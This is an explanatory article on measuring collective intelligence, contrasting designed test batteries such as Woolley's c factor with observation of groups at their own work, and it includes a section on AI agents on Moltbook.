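# Measuring collective intelligence: designed tasks or observed social activity

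## What it means to measure a group's ability

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems or reach outcomes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single voter, and later writers looked for the same kind of ability in ant colonies, committees and online forums. Researchers disagree about how to measure collective intelligence. Some set groups structured tasks and fix the conditions and scoring rule in advance. Others study naturally occurring activity, which is what a group does in its own setting without a task from a researcher.

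Suppose three people handle water-damage claims for an insurer. A researcher could give them half an hour to solve a sliding-tile puzzle together and count the moves they need. Or she could read their messages for a month as they do their usual work, and record which claims they settle, how fast, and how many come back with mistakes.

She can compare the team's puzzle score with any other team's, because every team faces the same puzzle and she knows the best possible solution. The score doesn't show whether the three would notice a problem nobody had given them, or whether skill at tiles is related to skill at claims. She learns from the month at work who asks whom for help, and which problems the team takes on or leaves alone. But another team had different claims that month, many claims have no agreed right answer, and she can't see how these three would have handled a problem that never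 came in.

### Ability and performance

Ability is what a group can do when it tries. Performance is what it did. Ability is one cause of performance among several: effort counts too, and so do tools, luck and opportunity, in the plain sense that a problem has to turn up before anyone can solve it. (Psychologists who study work draw a similar line between maximum and typical performance.)

A group's performance can be a misleading measure of its ability. Suppose a three-person claims team settles forty routine claims in a month and no difficult ones. The log of settled claims would look the same whether the team couldn't handle difficult claims, none arrived, or a supervisor took them herself.

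It is just as easy to overestimate a group's ability from its score on a puzzle. A puzzle comes with a stated problem, a time limit, and a reason for everyone to attend to the same thing at once. At work, the team has to supply all of these itself. Three people who are very good at solving stated problems but can never agree on which problem to take up will score well on the puzzle and do poorly at work.

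A test measures a group's ability only if the group tries, and a team sent by its manager to do puzzles may make little effort. Whether researchers use tests or observation, success is better evidence of ability than failure is of inability. A group that solves a hard problem was able to solve it, unless it got lucky or already knew the answer, but a group that doesn't solve it may have been unable, unwilling or busy. A tester can narrow these possibilities by paying for correct answers or checking that everyone took part, while an observer has to work with whatever the group happened to do during the period studied.

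### Two definitions of collective intelligence

Researchers use "collective intelligence" in two senses. In the first, it is a general ability across tasks, and a group has more of it if it tends to do better than other groups at many different things. In the second, a group shows collective intelligence when it does better than its members do, or, in a stricter version, better than its best member. A group can meet one definition without meeting the other. Three excellent mathematicians might beat every rival team at every task without ever improving on what the best of them would have done alone, while three beginners might do better than their best member every time and still come last.

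Researchers who compare a group with its own members speak of synergy. A group shows weak synergy if it does better than its average member, and strong synergy if it does better than its best member. An invented example shows how much the choice between these comparisons can change the result. Three claims handlers each answer the same ten multiple-choice questions, working separately.

| | Questions answered correctly | Score |
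|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Tom | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| Ravi | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 8 |
| At least two of the three | 1 to 7 | 7 |
| At least one of the three | 1 to 9 | 9 |

Suppose three people answer a set of questions separately. Their average score is 6, and the best scorer, Ravi, gets 8. If they then discuss the questions and score 7 together, they show weak synergy because they beat their average, but not strong synergy because they don't beat Ravi. The discussion does no better than a majority vote among their three separate answer sheets, which also gives 7.

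A nominal group is a set of people who work separately and whose answers someone else pools. Researchers use it as a baseline for measuring what interaction adds, because pooling alone can produce a gain. Condorcet's theorem describes this gain for majority votes, and three people is the smallest group in which it appears. If each of the three is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78 percent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784).

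If the three instead score 9 together, the synergy is strong. But for each of those nine questions, at least one of them already had the answer, and the group only had to recognise it when that person spoke up. A score of 10 would mean that the conversation had produced an answer none of the three had alone.

Psychologists have argued about this gap. In 1989, Larry Michaelsen and colleagues reported on students who took course tests alone and then immediately again in groups, with both results counting towards the grade. Of the 222 groups, 215 outscored their best member. In 1992, R. Scott Tindale and James Larson objected to using total scores. They went question by question and calculated the score a group would get if it correctly answered every question that at least one member had got right, which is the bottom row of the table. The groups never reached that score. So the classroom groups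 showed strong synergy by the usual definition, but there was no sign that discussion had created knowledge that the members lacked.

In *Collective Intelligence Quantified for Computer-Mediated Group Problem Solving*, Steinbock, Kaplan and colleagues (2002) ran an experiment with a timed puzzle like the one in the opening example. They had 57 university students solve the 8-Puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame until they are in order. Each student played alone and also in a group. In the group sessions, everyone had 30 seconds to vote on the next move, a chart showed how the votes stood, and the software made the move with the most votes. The score was the number of moves beyond the shortest possible solution, so lower was better.

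On hard puzzles, which needed at least nine moves, groups used about 10 surplus moves and the average student working alone used about 41, a difference too large to put down to chance. On easy puzzles, the groups' lead (about 5 surplus moves to 11) could have been chance. So could their small lead over the best solo player on hard puzzles (roughly 10 to 14). The experiment thus supports weak synergy on hard problems but leaves strong synergy unproven. Steinbock and colleagues used the average member as their standard, so they concluded that their groups had exhibited collective intelligence. A reader who used the best member as the standard would conclude that the experiment had not shown it.

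Two features of the design make the result harder to interpret. The best solo player was whoever had needed the fewest moves, so that benchmark reflects some good luck as well as skill. The groups also took 180 seconds per puzzle, against 52 for a student alone, partly because fast voters had to wait for slow ones. Steinbock and colleagues suggest that this extra thinking time may have improved the moves. A nominal group, voting on the same clock without seeing one another's votes, would have helped to separate the effects of waiting and voting from the effect of interaction. They left a comparison without the chart for a later experiment.

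### Correlations, factors and two kinds of validity

To claim that a group has general ability, a researcher needs more than one task. She gives many groups a test battery, a set of different tasks, and checks whether the groups that do well on one also do well on the others. The usual measure is the correlation, *r*, which ranges from −1 to +1. To calculate it for two tasks, she expresses each group's score on each task as a distance from that task's average, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores spread). She then multiplies each group's two numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and averages the products across all *n* groups: *r* = (1/*n*) Σ *z*₁*z*₂. If groups that score above average on a puzzle mostly score above average on brainstorming too, the products are mostly positive and *r* is well above zero. If the scores on the two tasks are unrelated, the positive and negative products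 cancel and *r* is near zero.

The method comes from research on individuals. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that children's results in different school subjects were all positively correlated. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, mathematics and music at 0.51, and the weakest pair, music and telling musical pitches apart, at 0.40. He proposed that results in every subject depended on one general ability, which he called *g*, and on an ability specific to that subject.

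Factor analysis is the statistical technique for testing proposals like that. An analyst starts from the table of correlations and looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would reproduce it. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If a single factor accounts for everything the tests share, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. In Spearman's data, one loading per subject comes close to reproducing the table. English has a loading of 0.80 and pitch discrimination 0.67, and their product, 0.54, matches the observed correlation. For mathematics and music the product is 0.48 against an observed 0.51, and for classics and French it is 0.84 against 0.83.

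The *g* factor is this single factor in an individual's scores on many mental tests. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test. It summarises differences within a population, so someone can be high on *g* compared with other people, but it makes no sense to say that half of her intelligence consists of it. Its value also depends on which tests are in the battery. Researchers who applied the method to groups call the corresponding factor the *c* factor.

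A good fit to one factor does not prove that one ability exists, as Godfrey Thomson pointed out soon after Spearman proposed *g*. If the mind has many small, independent abilities and each test draws on a different handful, two tests will usually share some of them. Their scores will then correlate, and factor analysis will return a general factor even though there is no general ability. Spearman and Thomson could therefore explain the same scores differently. Group test scores are open to the same two explanations, and statistics on those scores alone cannot settle which is right.

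Psychologists therefore also check a test for two kinds of validity. Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is named after. A "group ability" score would have low construct validity if it reflected only how fast the group's members read. Predictive validity is the extent to which the score forecasts something outside the test. To check it, a researcher picks a criterion task that is not in the test battery and sees whether groups with high scores do better at it.

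A test can have either kind of validity without much of the other. If claims work and puzzles both reward fast reading, puzzle scores will predict performance on claims work but be a poor measure of how well the three people work together. An accurate measure of how well they work together might predict nothing in an office where each handles her own files. Both kinds of validity matter for observation too. Someone who counts messages in a month's log and calls the total "collaboration" is making a claim about construct validity, and needs as much evidence for it as a test designer does.

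### "Top-down" and "emergent"

Two words cause trouble in this literature because each has a pair of meanings that sound alike.

"Top-down" can describe either who chose the tasks or the order in which they are given. In the first sense, a researcher works top-down by designing tasks and bringing them to a group, rather than by judging the group from its own activity. The second sense applies to tests with levels of difficulty, which might range from answering a message to joint reasoning. A tester works top-down by starting at the hardest level and moving to easier ones only when the group fails. The 8-Puzzle experiment was top-down only in the first sense, because researchers designed the puzzles but made each one slightly harder than the one before.

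"Emergent" usually describes an ability that arises from interaction and that no member has alone. For example, each foraging ant lays a scent trail and tends to follow strong trails. Popular paths gather more scent and unpopular ones fade, so the colony ends up on a good route that no single ant worked out. Writers also use the word for the method of inferring what a group is like from activity nobody prompted. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, contrast designed experiments, which have "predefined interaction rules", with the study of "emergent behaviors in organic settings". A designed test can also find emergence, though this wording can suggest that only observation does. A joint score of 10 in the table above would be an instance. An observer may also read a vast log of spontaneous activity and find only many members working side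 by side, with no emergent ability.

### AI agents and Moltbook

The dispute over method now extends to groups with no people in them. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. An AI agent combines such a model with software that lets it act over many steps, such as opening files, running programs or sending messages. Moltbook, which Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026, is a social network for these agents. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities called "submolts", and its rules allow people only to read. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that works on the user's own computer; users create an agent and then direct it to join, according to Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Meta, the parent company of Facebook,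 announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed sum. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs as part of the deal, according to Reuters' *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). Meta still owns the site, which was running on 1 October 2026. It listed 2.92 million registered agents that day, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian business magazine Exame.

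The size of this group depends on what one counts. Only 214,000 of the registered agents, about 7 percent, appeared as verified, meaning that a human owner had claimed the account. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) puts the number of active agents at about 185,000, based on more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Activity is even more concentrated. Ten accounts wrote 52 percent of the posts that Exame sampled from June to September.

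The independence of the agents is also uncertain. Moltbook's instructions recommend that an agent return every 30 minutes to read, reply and vote. An account can thus stay active without a human command for each message, but its operator may still have chosen its goals and subjects. The site screens posters with a puzzle meant for machines, but a person can get past it by setting up a program that gives the puzzle to an AI. Some of the activity that appears to come from agents will therefore come from their owners.

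Moltbook is an agent population, meaning many agents, run by different operators, that interact without an assigned common task. Its posts and comments record the agents' performance, but the effort and opportunity behind that performance are largely unknown. To find out what these agents could do together, a researcher has to give them a problem. In the Superminds Test, agents controlled by the researchers post tasks on the site, and no agent there is obliged to answer.

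## The case for designed tasks

Researchers who favour designed tasks base their argument on intelligence testing. A psychologist can test a person in an hour or less, and the score helps predict school grades, success in many occupations and lifespan. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar measure for groups. They defined collective intelligence as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks.

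### What a tester can control

It is hard to tell why a claims team is good by watching it work. The manager may have put her best people on it or sent it the easy claims. A tester can rule out both explanations by assigning people to groups at random and giving every group the same tasks, tools and time. If one group still does much better than another across many tasks, the likely cause is its members or the way they work together.

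With a designed task, the tester also has a scoring rule, even when there is no single right answer. Anita Woolley, an organisational psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes one for brainstorming in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*. The tester counts a group's different ideas and gives more credit for those that few other groups had.

A tester can change one feature of a task and keep the rest the same, which helps separate one ability from another. An office log would rarely contain two cases that match so closely. In a typing task that Woolley describes, members copy a text into a shared document as fast as they can. In a harder version, each member may type only certain words, so they must coordinate much more closely. A group that does well on the ordinary version and badly on the harder one probably has fast typists who coordinate poorly.

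Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in *Superminds Test* that an observer who sees a good outcome in an online population can't easily tell whether the members achieved it together or were merely active in the same place.

The last argument is that designed tasks can save effort. If a single score predicts how well a group will do many kinds of work, researchers don't have to study each kind separately. A researcher who wants to know whether a new chat tool helps teams could measure its effect on the score and expect similar effects on other work. Woolley and colleagues call this an "economy of effort". This only works if the score reflects something stable about the group, so they had to show that groups have such a trait.

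### Four kinds of task

A battery made up only of word puzzles might show no more than that some groups are good at word puzzles. To avoid this, Woolley and colleagues chose tasks from all four parts of a classification that the social psychologist Joseph McGrath published in 1984. He sorted tasks by what members have to do together:

- In a *generate* task, the group produces ideas, as in brainstorming.
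- In a *choose* task, it settles on one answer. There may be a correct one, as in unscrambling a word, or the group may have to use its judgement, as in rating poems.
- In a *negotiate* task, the members want different things and have to reach an arrangement.
- In an *execute* task, they carry out coordinated physical work, such as typing a text together.

Woolley gives the minimum effort game as an example of negotiation. Each member picks a number without talking to the others, and her payoff depends on her own number and the lowest number anyone picked. Everyone earns the most if they all pick 5. But a member who picks 5 while someone else picks 1 loses points, so she has to decide how much she trusts the others.

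Tasks of the same kind can also differ in how much the members depend on one another. In an election, each person votes alone and someone adds up the votes. When a group checks a long calculation, one person hands her work to the next. In a Sudoku with several valid solutions, every number one member enters limits what the others can enter. Woolley argues that the tasks in a battery should vary more in the kind of collaboration they need than in their subject matter, because the aim is to measure how well people work together.

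### The 2010 experiments

Woolley and colleagues ran two experiments with 699 people in 192 groups. In one, they randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, which worked for up to five hours. Each person first took an intelligence test. The groups then did five tasks: brainstorming, matrix reasoning (finding the shape that completes a pattern), moral judgements, planning a shopping trip, and typing. Each group then played checkers against a computer as the criterion task.

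The other experiment had 152 groups of two to five people, a wider range of tasks and a different intelligence test. Its criterion task was an architectural design problem that the researchers modelled on complex research and development work.

| | Checkers experiment | Architecture experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 40 | 152 |
| Share of variance, first factor | 43% | 44% |
| Share of variance, second factor | 18% | 20% |
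| Weight of *c* in predicting the criterion | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Weight of members' average intelligence | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Weight of the most intelligent member's score | 0.01 | 0.12 |

In both experiments, a single factor, *c*, accounted for more than twice as much of the variance in groups' scores as the next factor did. Each weight in the table is the expected difference in the criterion score, in standard deviations, between two groups that differ by one standard deviation on that predictor and score the same on the other. Only the weights for *c* were statistically significant.

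Without adjustment for intelligence, *c* correlated with the checkers result at 0.52, compared with 0.18 for members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the best member's. The design problem allowed a more informative comparison because 63 people also did it alone. Among them, intelligence correlated with the result at 0.33. Among groups, the correlation with members' average intelligence was only 0.18, which could have been chance. So more intelligent people tended to do better on this task alone, but members' average intelligence was a poor guide to how well a group would do.

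The checkers game came at the end of the same session as the battery, so the results show that the score predicted success at another task, but they don't test whether it predicts success at a later date. Three people who were tired or had quarrelled that day would have done badly at both. Woolley and colleagues left open whether a short test could predict a sales team's long-term effectiveness. The figure of 0.52 also looks high beside later evidence. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found an average correlation of 0.26 between *c* and criterion tasks across 857 groups.

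### From task scores to a *c* score

The groups in the checkers experiment scored between 2 and 17 on matrix reasoning and between 148 and 1,169 on typing. If researchers added up the raw scores, the total would depend almost entirely on typing. They therefore convert each score to the number of standard deviations it falls from that task's average (*z*). The table shows these *z* scores for an invented group, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

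| Task | Average | Standard deviation | Invented group | *z* | Task's correlation with *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 28.33 | 11.36 | 40 | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Matrix reasoning | 11.05 | 3.02 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Moral judgements | 57.35 | 10.96 | 52 | −0.49 | 0.42 |
| Shopping trip | 46.92 | 19.64 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Typing | 596.13 | 263.74 | 700 | 0.39 | 0.80 |

Next she calculates the correlation between every pair of the five tasks, which gives ten correlations. In this experiment all ten were positive, with an average of 0.28. The lowest was 0.12, between brainstorming and moral judgements, and the highest was 0.50, between matrix reasoning and typing.

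Factor analysis then turns these ten numbers into a factor. Every standardised score has a variance of 1, so five tasks have a total variance of 5. The analyst finds the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most across groups, with the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The variance of this sum is the first eigenvalue. Dividing it by 5 gives the share of the total variance that the first factor accounts for.

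The calculation is easy if every pair of tasks has the same correlation, *r*. The best weights are then equal, and for *k* tasks each weight is 1/√*k*. The sum's variance is (1/*k*) × [*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*], which simplifies to

first eigenvalue = 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*.

If five tasks all correlated at 0.28, the first eigenvalue of their correlation matrix would be 1 + 4 × 0.28 = 2.12, and the first factor would account for 2.12 / 5, or 42 percent, of the variance. The real correlations are unequal, so giving more weight to the tasks that correlate best with the others raises the eigenvalue to about 2.16 and the share to the 43 percent that Woolley and colleagues reported.

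The first factor's share of the variance depends on the number of tasks as well as their average correlation. By the same formula, ten tasks with the same average correlation would give a first eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52, or 35 percent of the total variance of 10, even though the groups would be just as consistent from task to task. If five tasks had nothing in common, so that *r* was zero, the first eigenvalue would still be 1 and the first factor would still account for 20 percent. The 43 percent is therefore 23 points above the lowest possible result for five tasks.

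Even if five abilities were unrelated, their scores would correlate slightly by chance in a sample of 40 groups, and the first eigenvalue would exceed 1. Woolley and colleagues checked for this with parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues with those from random data. The resulting threshold was 1.38, or about 28 percent of the variance for five tasks, and only the first factor exceeded it in each experiment.

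The evidence for a common factor in these scores is good, but the comparison with individual intelligence is weaker than it looks. Woolley and colleagues point out that the first factor's 43 percent of the variance is within the 30 to 50 percent typical of individual tests. However, a battery of ten tests would need an average correlation of about 0.37 to reach 43 percent, while theirs needed only 0.28 because it had five tests. They also used a stricter method that leaves out variance specific to a single task, and by that method the first factor accounted for 31 percent in the checkers experiment and 35 percent in the architecture experiment.

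The last step is to give each group a *c* score, a weighted average of its results in which tasks that correlate more strongly with the factor get more weight. The last column of the table can serve as approximate weights. For the invented group, multiplying each *z* by its weight and adding the products gives 1.78. These sums have a standard deviation of 2.14 across the groups, so the group's *c* score is 1.78 / 2.14 = 0.83, a little under one standard deviation above average.

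This battery weighted some tasks more heavily than others. An extra standard deviation on matrix reasoning adds about 0.40 to a group's *c* score, while the same improvement on brainstorming adds about 0.18, so a group could be brilliant at brainstorming and still have an ordinary score.

### Which groups scored high

Woolley and colleagues looked for things that went with a high *c* score. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict it. Three other things did:

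- **Social sensitivity** is how well people read one another. The researchers measured it with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which a person looks at photographs of eyes and chooses the word that describes what the owner is feeling or thinking. The members' average score correlated with *c* at 0.26.
- **Equality of speaking turns** came from electronic badges that some of the groups wore. The more unequal the number of turns, the lower the *c* score (−0.41). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to do worse.
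- **The share of women** correlated with *c* at 0.23. The women in the sample scored higher than the men on the Eyes test, and this seemed to account for much of the link.

When Woolley and colleagues put the three into one analysis, they had similar predictive power, but only social sensitivity was statistically significant.

These correlations are modest, and they differ less from the correlations with intelligence than the paper's summary suggests. Across both experiments, *c* correlated with members' average intelligence at 0.15 and with the best member's at 0.19. The summary describes *c* as "not strongly correlated" with intelligence but as correlated with the share of women, although that correlation was 0.23, only 0.04 higher than the one for the best member's intelligence. In the checkers experiment, *c* correlated with the best member's intelligence at 0.27. This was not significant,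 but with only 40 groups, the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to about 0.5.

The correlations also don't show that making people take turns would raise a group's score, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random but didn't control who spoke. Taking turns evenly may help a group solve problems, but people may also join in more when the work is going well.

### Online groups and a larger sample

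If the Eyes test predicted *c* because it measured how well people read faces, it should not predict *c* in groups whose members communicate only by text and can't see one another's eyes. Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* with 272 people in 68 groups of four. They randomly assigned 32 groups to work around a table and 36 to work online. The online members sat in a large room among people from other groups, did not know who their partners were, and could communicate only by text chat.

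The battery took 64 minutes, far less than the five hours some groups spent in 2010. It included thinking of uses for a brick, solving a Sudoku, unscrambling words, typing, remembering details of a video, and finding the most frequent object in a crowded grid. In one judgement task, groups predicted how a larger sample of Americans would rate slogans and images, so the researchers could check their answers.

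The first factor accounted for 49 percent of the variance in face-to-face groups and 41 percent in online groups. The average Eyes score correlated with *c* at 0.53 in face-to-face groups and 0.55 in online groups. Engel and colleagues concluded that the Eyes test measures a broader skill at working out what other people think and feel, and that this skill matters when people communicate by text as well.

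The researchers also recorded the groups' communication, using a microphone for each person at the table and chat logs online. Groups that communicated more had higher *c* scores (correlations of 0.52 and 0.47), and groups in which one or two people dominated had lower scores (−0.30 and −0.41).

With more than a dozen tasks in the battery, a first factor of this size is harder to get than with five. But 32 or 36 groups is a small sample for so many tasks, and small samples tend to inflate the first factor. The battery also had no negotiation tasks, so it measured less of how groups handle conflicting interests. Engel and colleagues reported no criterion task and relied on earlier work for the claim that *c* predicts performance outside the battery.

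*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used a much larger sample, pooling 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The groups met in person or online and included both strangers and people who already worked together. Riedl and colleagues found strong support for a general factor, and *c* predicted performance on a range of criterion tasks outside the battery. Two of the five authors, Thomas Malone and Anita Woolley, had also worked on the 2010 experiments, so this was not a fully independent check.

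Riedl and colleagues then found that the way a group collaborated predicted *c* better than its members' individual skill or the make-up of the group. Collaboration was about twice as important as individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). Other predictors were members' social perceptiveness, the share of women, age diversity, and group size.

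Woolley describes three parts of collaboration: how much effort members put in, how well they plan the work, and whether each person does what she is good at. Suppose one of the three claims handlers reads building plans far better than the others. If she spends the session typing while a colleague struggles with the plans, the group is using its skills poorly, however clever its members are.

These measures partly overlap with what they predict. The collaboration data describe how members worked on the tasks, and *c* comes from their scores on the same tasks. In a typing task, for instance, a group that puts in more effort types more text, and the amount of text is a large part of its score. The ranking is therefore better evidence about what happened in high-scoring groups than about what would make a low-scoring group score high. Other researchers dispute that a single factor exists, or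 argue that members' intelligence explains it. Woolley replies that the result depends partly on which tasks are chosen and on whether several members can enter answers at once.

### Do these studies settle the method?

In April 2026, Li and colleagues cited the 2010 experiments and a 2009 paper on online crowds to support the view that collective intelligence "should be evaluated top-down through structured tasks" and not inferred from observing social activity. They then applied this principle to the AI agents on Moltbook.

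The 2010 experiments show that a group's score on a battery of tasks can predict its performance on another task. But Woolley and colleagues compared *c* with members' intelligence as a predictor, not with measures taken from observation. To compare the two methods, a researcher would have to test a set of groups, observe the same groups at their own work, and find out which measure better predicted some further outcome.

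Woolley and colleagues also relied on observation for one of their findings. The figures for speaking turns came from recordings, and they correlated more strongly with *c* (−0.41) than social sensitivity or the share of women did. This is only limited support for observing groups in their own settings, because the conversations took place in a laboratory session. The researchers also needed the test's *c* scores, along with the recordings, to find that groups with more equal turns tended to perform better.

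The rule also differs from the 2010 work in what it requires of a test. Li and colleagues want tasks that isolate different levels of ability, so that they can see where a group fails. Woolley and colleagues instead combined many tasks into one score, so two groups can have the same *c* score although one is weak at generating ideas and the other at typing. Li and colleagues also define collective intelligence as doing better than the best member, and cite the 2010 paper for that definition. But Woolley and colleagues defined it there as general ability across tasks, and their results don't show whether any group outperformed its best member.

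Li and colleagues may still be right that Moltbook needs a test. Their worry about mistaking coincidence for cooperation is a good reason to set tasks, whatever the earlier studies showed. But they also needed observation to interpret their own test: when most of their posts got no reply, they examined ordinary activity across the site to see whether other posts also went unanswered.

*Harnessing Crowds* (Malone, Laubacher and Dellarocas, 2009) gives Li and colleagues' rule even less support. Malone and colleagues proposed describing systems in which many people contribute to a result by asking who does the work, why they do it, what they do and how. They called the possible answers "genes", which managers could combine to design new systems. Li and colleagues cite the paper to show that researchers can break collective intelligence down into parts, which is fair. But Malone and colleagues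 found those parts by looking at systems that were already running, such as Google, Wikipedia and Threadless, which sells T-shirts designed by its users. They studied more than 250 examples from the web, according to P2P Foundation's *Mapping the Genome of Collective Intelligence*.

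## The case for observing groups at their own work

Designed tasks measure a group by its results, and Janssens, Meslec and Leenders (2022), in *Collective intelligence in teams*, object to this. They accept that good results are evidence of collective intelligence, but they think the intelligence itself lies in how the members work together. They compare this to individual intelligence tests, where a person's right answers result from her intelligence but are not the intelligence itself.

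They define collective intelligence as collective behaviour that unfolds over time, suits the team's environment and serves the members' shared goals. By behaviour they mostly mean communication, including what members talk about, who takes part and how fast the exchange goes. A team could meet this definition without a high *c* score and without outperforming its best member.

### Behaviour, time and environment

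Janssens and colleagues want researchers to study a team's behaviour directly, for three reasons. First, organisations give work to a team because it needs more time or knowledge than one person has, so coordination is central to what a team is. Second, scores tend to assume a right answer, which real work often lacks, and events outside the team's control can ruin a well-run project. Third, a researcher who measures an ability only by its results may be picking up other causes of those results. If a supervisor approves a claims team's decisions without checking them, the team's record will make its teamwork look better than it is. Janssens and colleagues grant that this risk shrinks as more studies find the same pattern.

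Janssens and colleagues also want researchers to follow teams over time. A team has to make sense of a problem, share what its members know, compare solutions, agree on one and carry it out, which can take months. Most studies measure a team only once. Janssens and colleagues expect a new team to improve quickly, level off and then perhaps improve again, and they expect some teams to get worse when conditions change. If they are right, a *c* score from one afternoon could go out of date. This is a conjecture, and they have no figures for how fast teams change.

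The environment matters because the same behaviour can be right in one situation and wrong in another. During a routine operation, a surgical team mostly follows protocol. If the patient's heart stops, the team has to work faster and improvise. Janssens and colleagues count events inside the team, such as losing a member, as part of its environment. They add that a team can sometimes change its environment, for example by lobbying for more staff.

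*Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* supports the general point with an experiment in a realistic 3D setting. People's success depended on how they combined their own information with what they learned from others, and on how changeable the environment was. Putting them together was not enough to make them collectively intelligent.

Janssens and colleagues illustrate their approach with a group of physicians who meet every week to decide on treatment plans. A researcher interested in the *c* factor would give the group a test battery and expect a high-scoring group to make good plans. A researcher interested in synergy would compare the group's plan with the best plan from a single physician, so someone would have to judge which plan is best.

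Janssens and colleagues would read a transcript of the meeting instead. Medical experts often think a quick discussion among a few people suits a simple case, while a difficult case needs a slower discussion in which more specialists speak and question one another. On this view, a group that adapts its discussion to the case is more intelligent than one that discusses every case the same way.

But experts have to decide which behaviour suits which case, and they presumably judge this from how earlier patients fared, so the measure still depends partly on results. If the experts are wrong, a group could score highest for a style of discussion that harms patients. Janssens and colleagues expect intelligent teams to get good results more often. Researchers could test this by rating transcripts without knowing the results and then checking how the patients did, but Janssens and colleagues propose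 a research programme and don't report such a test.

### What a total can hide

Woolley and colleagues found in 2010 that groups with more equal numbers of speaking turns had higher *c* scores. Janssens and colleagues object to adding up the turns over a whole session, because equal speaking may be right at one point and wrong at another.

Suppose the three claims handlers, Ines, Tom and Ravi, meet to discuss a flooded house. In the first half they have to work out what happened, and each has interviewed a different witness. In the second half they have to trace the leak through the building plans, which only Ravi can read. Each half has 30 speaking turns. The table shows three ways the meeting could go, listing the turns taken by Ines, Tom and Ravi, in that order.

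| | Working out what happened | Reading the plans | Whole meeting | Standard deviation, whole meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting A | 10, 10, 10 | 2, 2, 26 | 12, 12, 36 | 11.3 |
| Meeting B | 2, 2, 26 | 10, 10, 10 | 12, 12, 36 | 11.3 |
| Meeting C | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 20, 20, 20 | 0 |

The standard deviation measures how unequal the turns were. It is the same for meetings A and B and best for meeting C, but meeting A was the only one in which the team handled both halves well, and meeting B was the worst. In meeting A, everyone reported what their witness had said, and then Ravi explained the plans. In meeting B, Ravi talked over the other two while they had something to report, and then two people who couldn't read the plans took two thirds of the turns. Meeting C went well until the team reached the plans.

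Adding up how much each person spoke can also make a lopsided discussion look equal. If three people each dominated a different third of a meeting, their totals would match.

The example shows what a total can hide, but not how often it does. In the 2010 sessions, the totals correlated with *c* scores, so they carried some information. Because the objection is to totals, a tester can avoid it by dividing her recordings into phases.

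Nguyen, Woolley and Gonzalez (2025), in *Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams*, measured behaviour over time in this way. They had 34 teams of two medics and two engineers play an online search-and-rescue game without talking to one another. Some victims needed a medic and an engineer beside them at the same time. The researchers calculated measures of the players' movements every three seconds and found that high- and low-scoring teams showed different patterns as the game went on. So researchers can accept much of what Janssens and colleagues say about behaviour and time and still choose the task themselves.

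### Recording and analysing behaviour

For a short meeting, Janssens and colleagues recommend recording who said what to whom, and when. For a project that lasts months, they suggest using minutes, emails, brief surveys, or electronic badges that register who is in the same room. Trained coders then sort what people said and did into categories, such as planning the work or proposing a solution. Much of this coding goes back to a set of categories that the social psychologist Robert Bales published in 1950.

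Researchers can analyse the coded sequence in several ways. They can use a relational event model to estimate how past exchanges affect the rate at which one member addresses another. They might find that Ravi is three times as likely to speak to Tom just after Tom has spoken to him. Software called THEME searches for sequences that recur more often than they would by chance, and typically finds a few dozen. Researchers can also build a simulation in which artificial team members follow rules taken from the recordings. They can then remove a member or change the task and see whether the same behaviour still works.

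These methods show what a team's habits are, but a researcher still has to judge whether the habits suit the situation.

### A navigation team at sea

The classic field study of a team at work, Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), is older than these methods. In November 1980, Hutchins was aboard a US Navy ship to study the people who ran its steam engines. He spent most of his last day on the bridge, where the navigation team interested him most. He began studying such teams in earnest in 1984, and the book describes what he saw, using transcripts of audio recordings. "In the wild" means in everyday settings, as opposed to the laboratory.

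Close to land, the team has to work out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on either side of the ship sight landmarks and report their bearings by telephone. Another sailor writes the bearings down, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart. The lines cross at the ship's position. Since no one person does the whole calculation, Hutchins treats the team and its instruments as a single system that computes the position.

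He argues that such a system has abilities that nobody could predict from knowing its members, partly because of how they communicate. He simulated groups of simple neural networks that exchanged their interpretations of a situation, and found that more communication was not always better. Networks that influenced one another too strongly too early could settle on a shared interpretation before they had processed the evidence.

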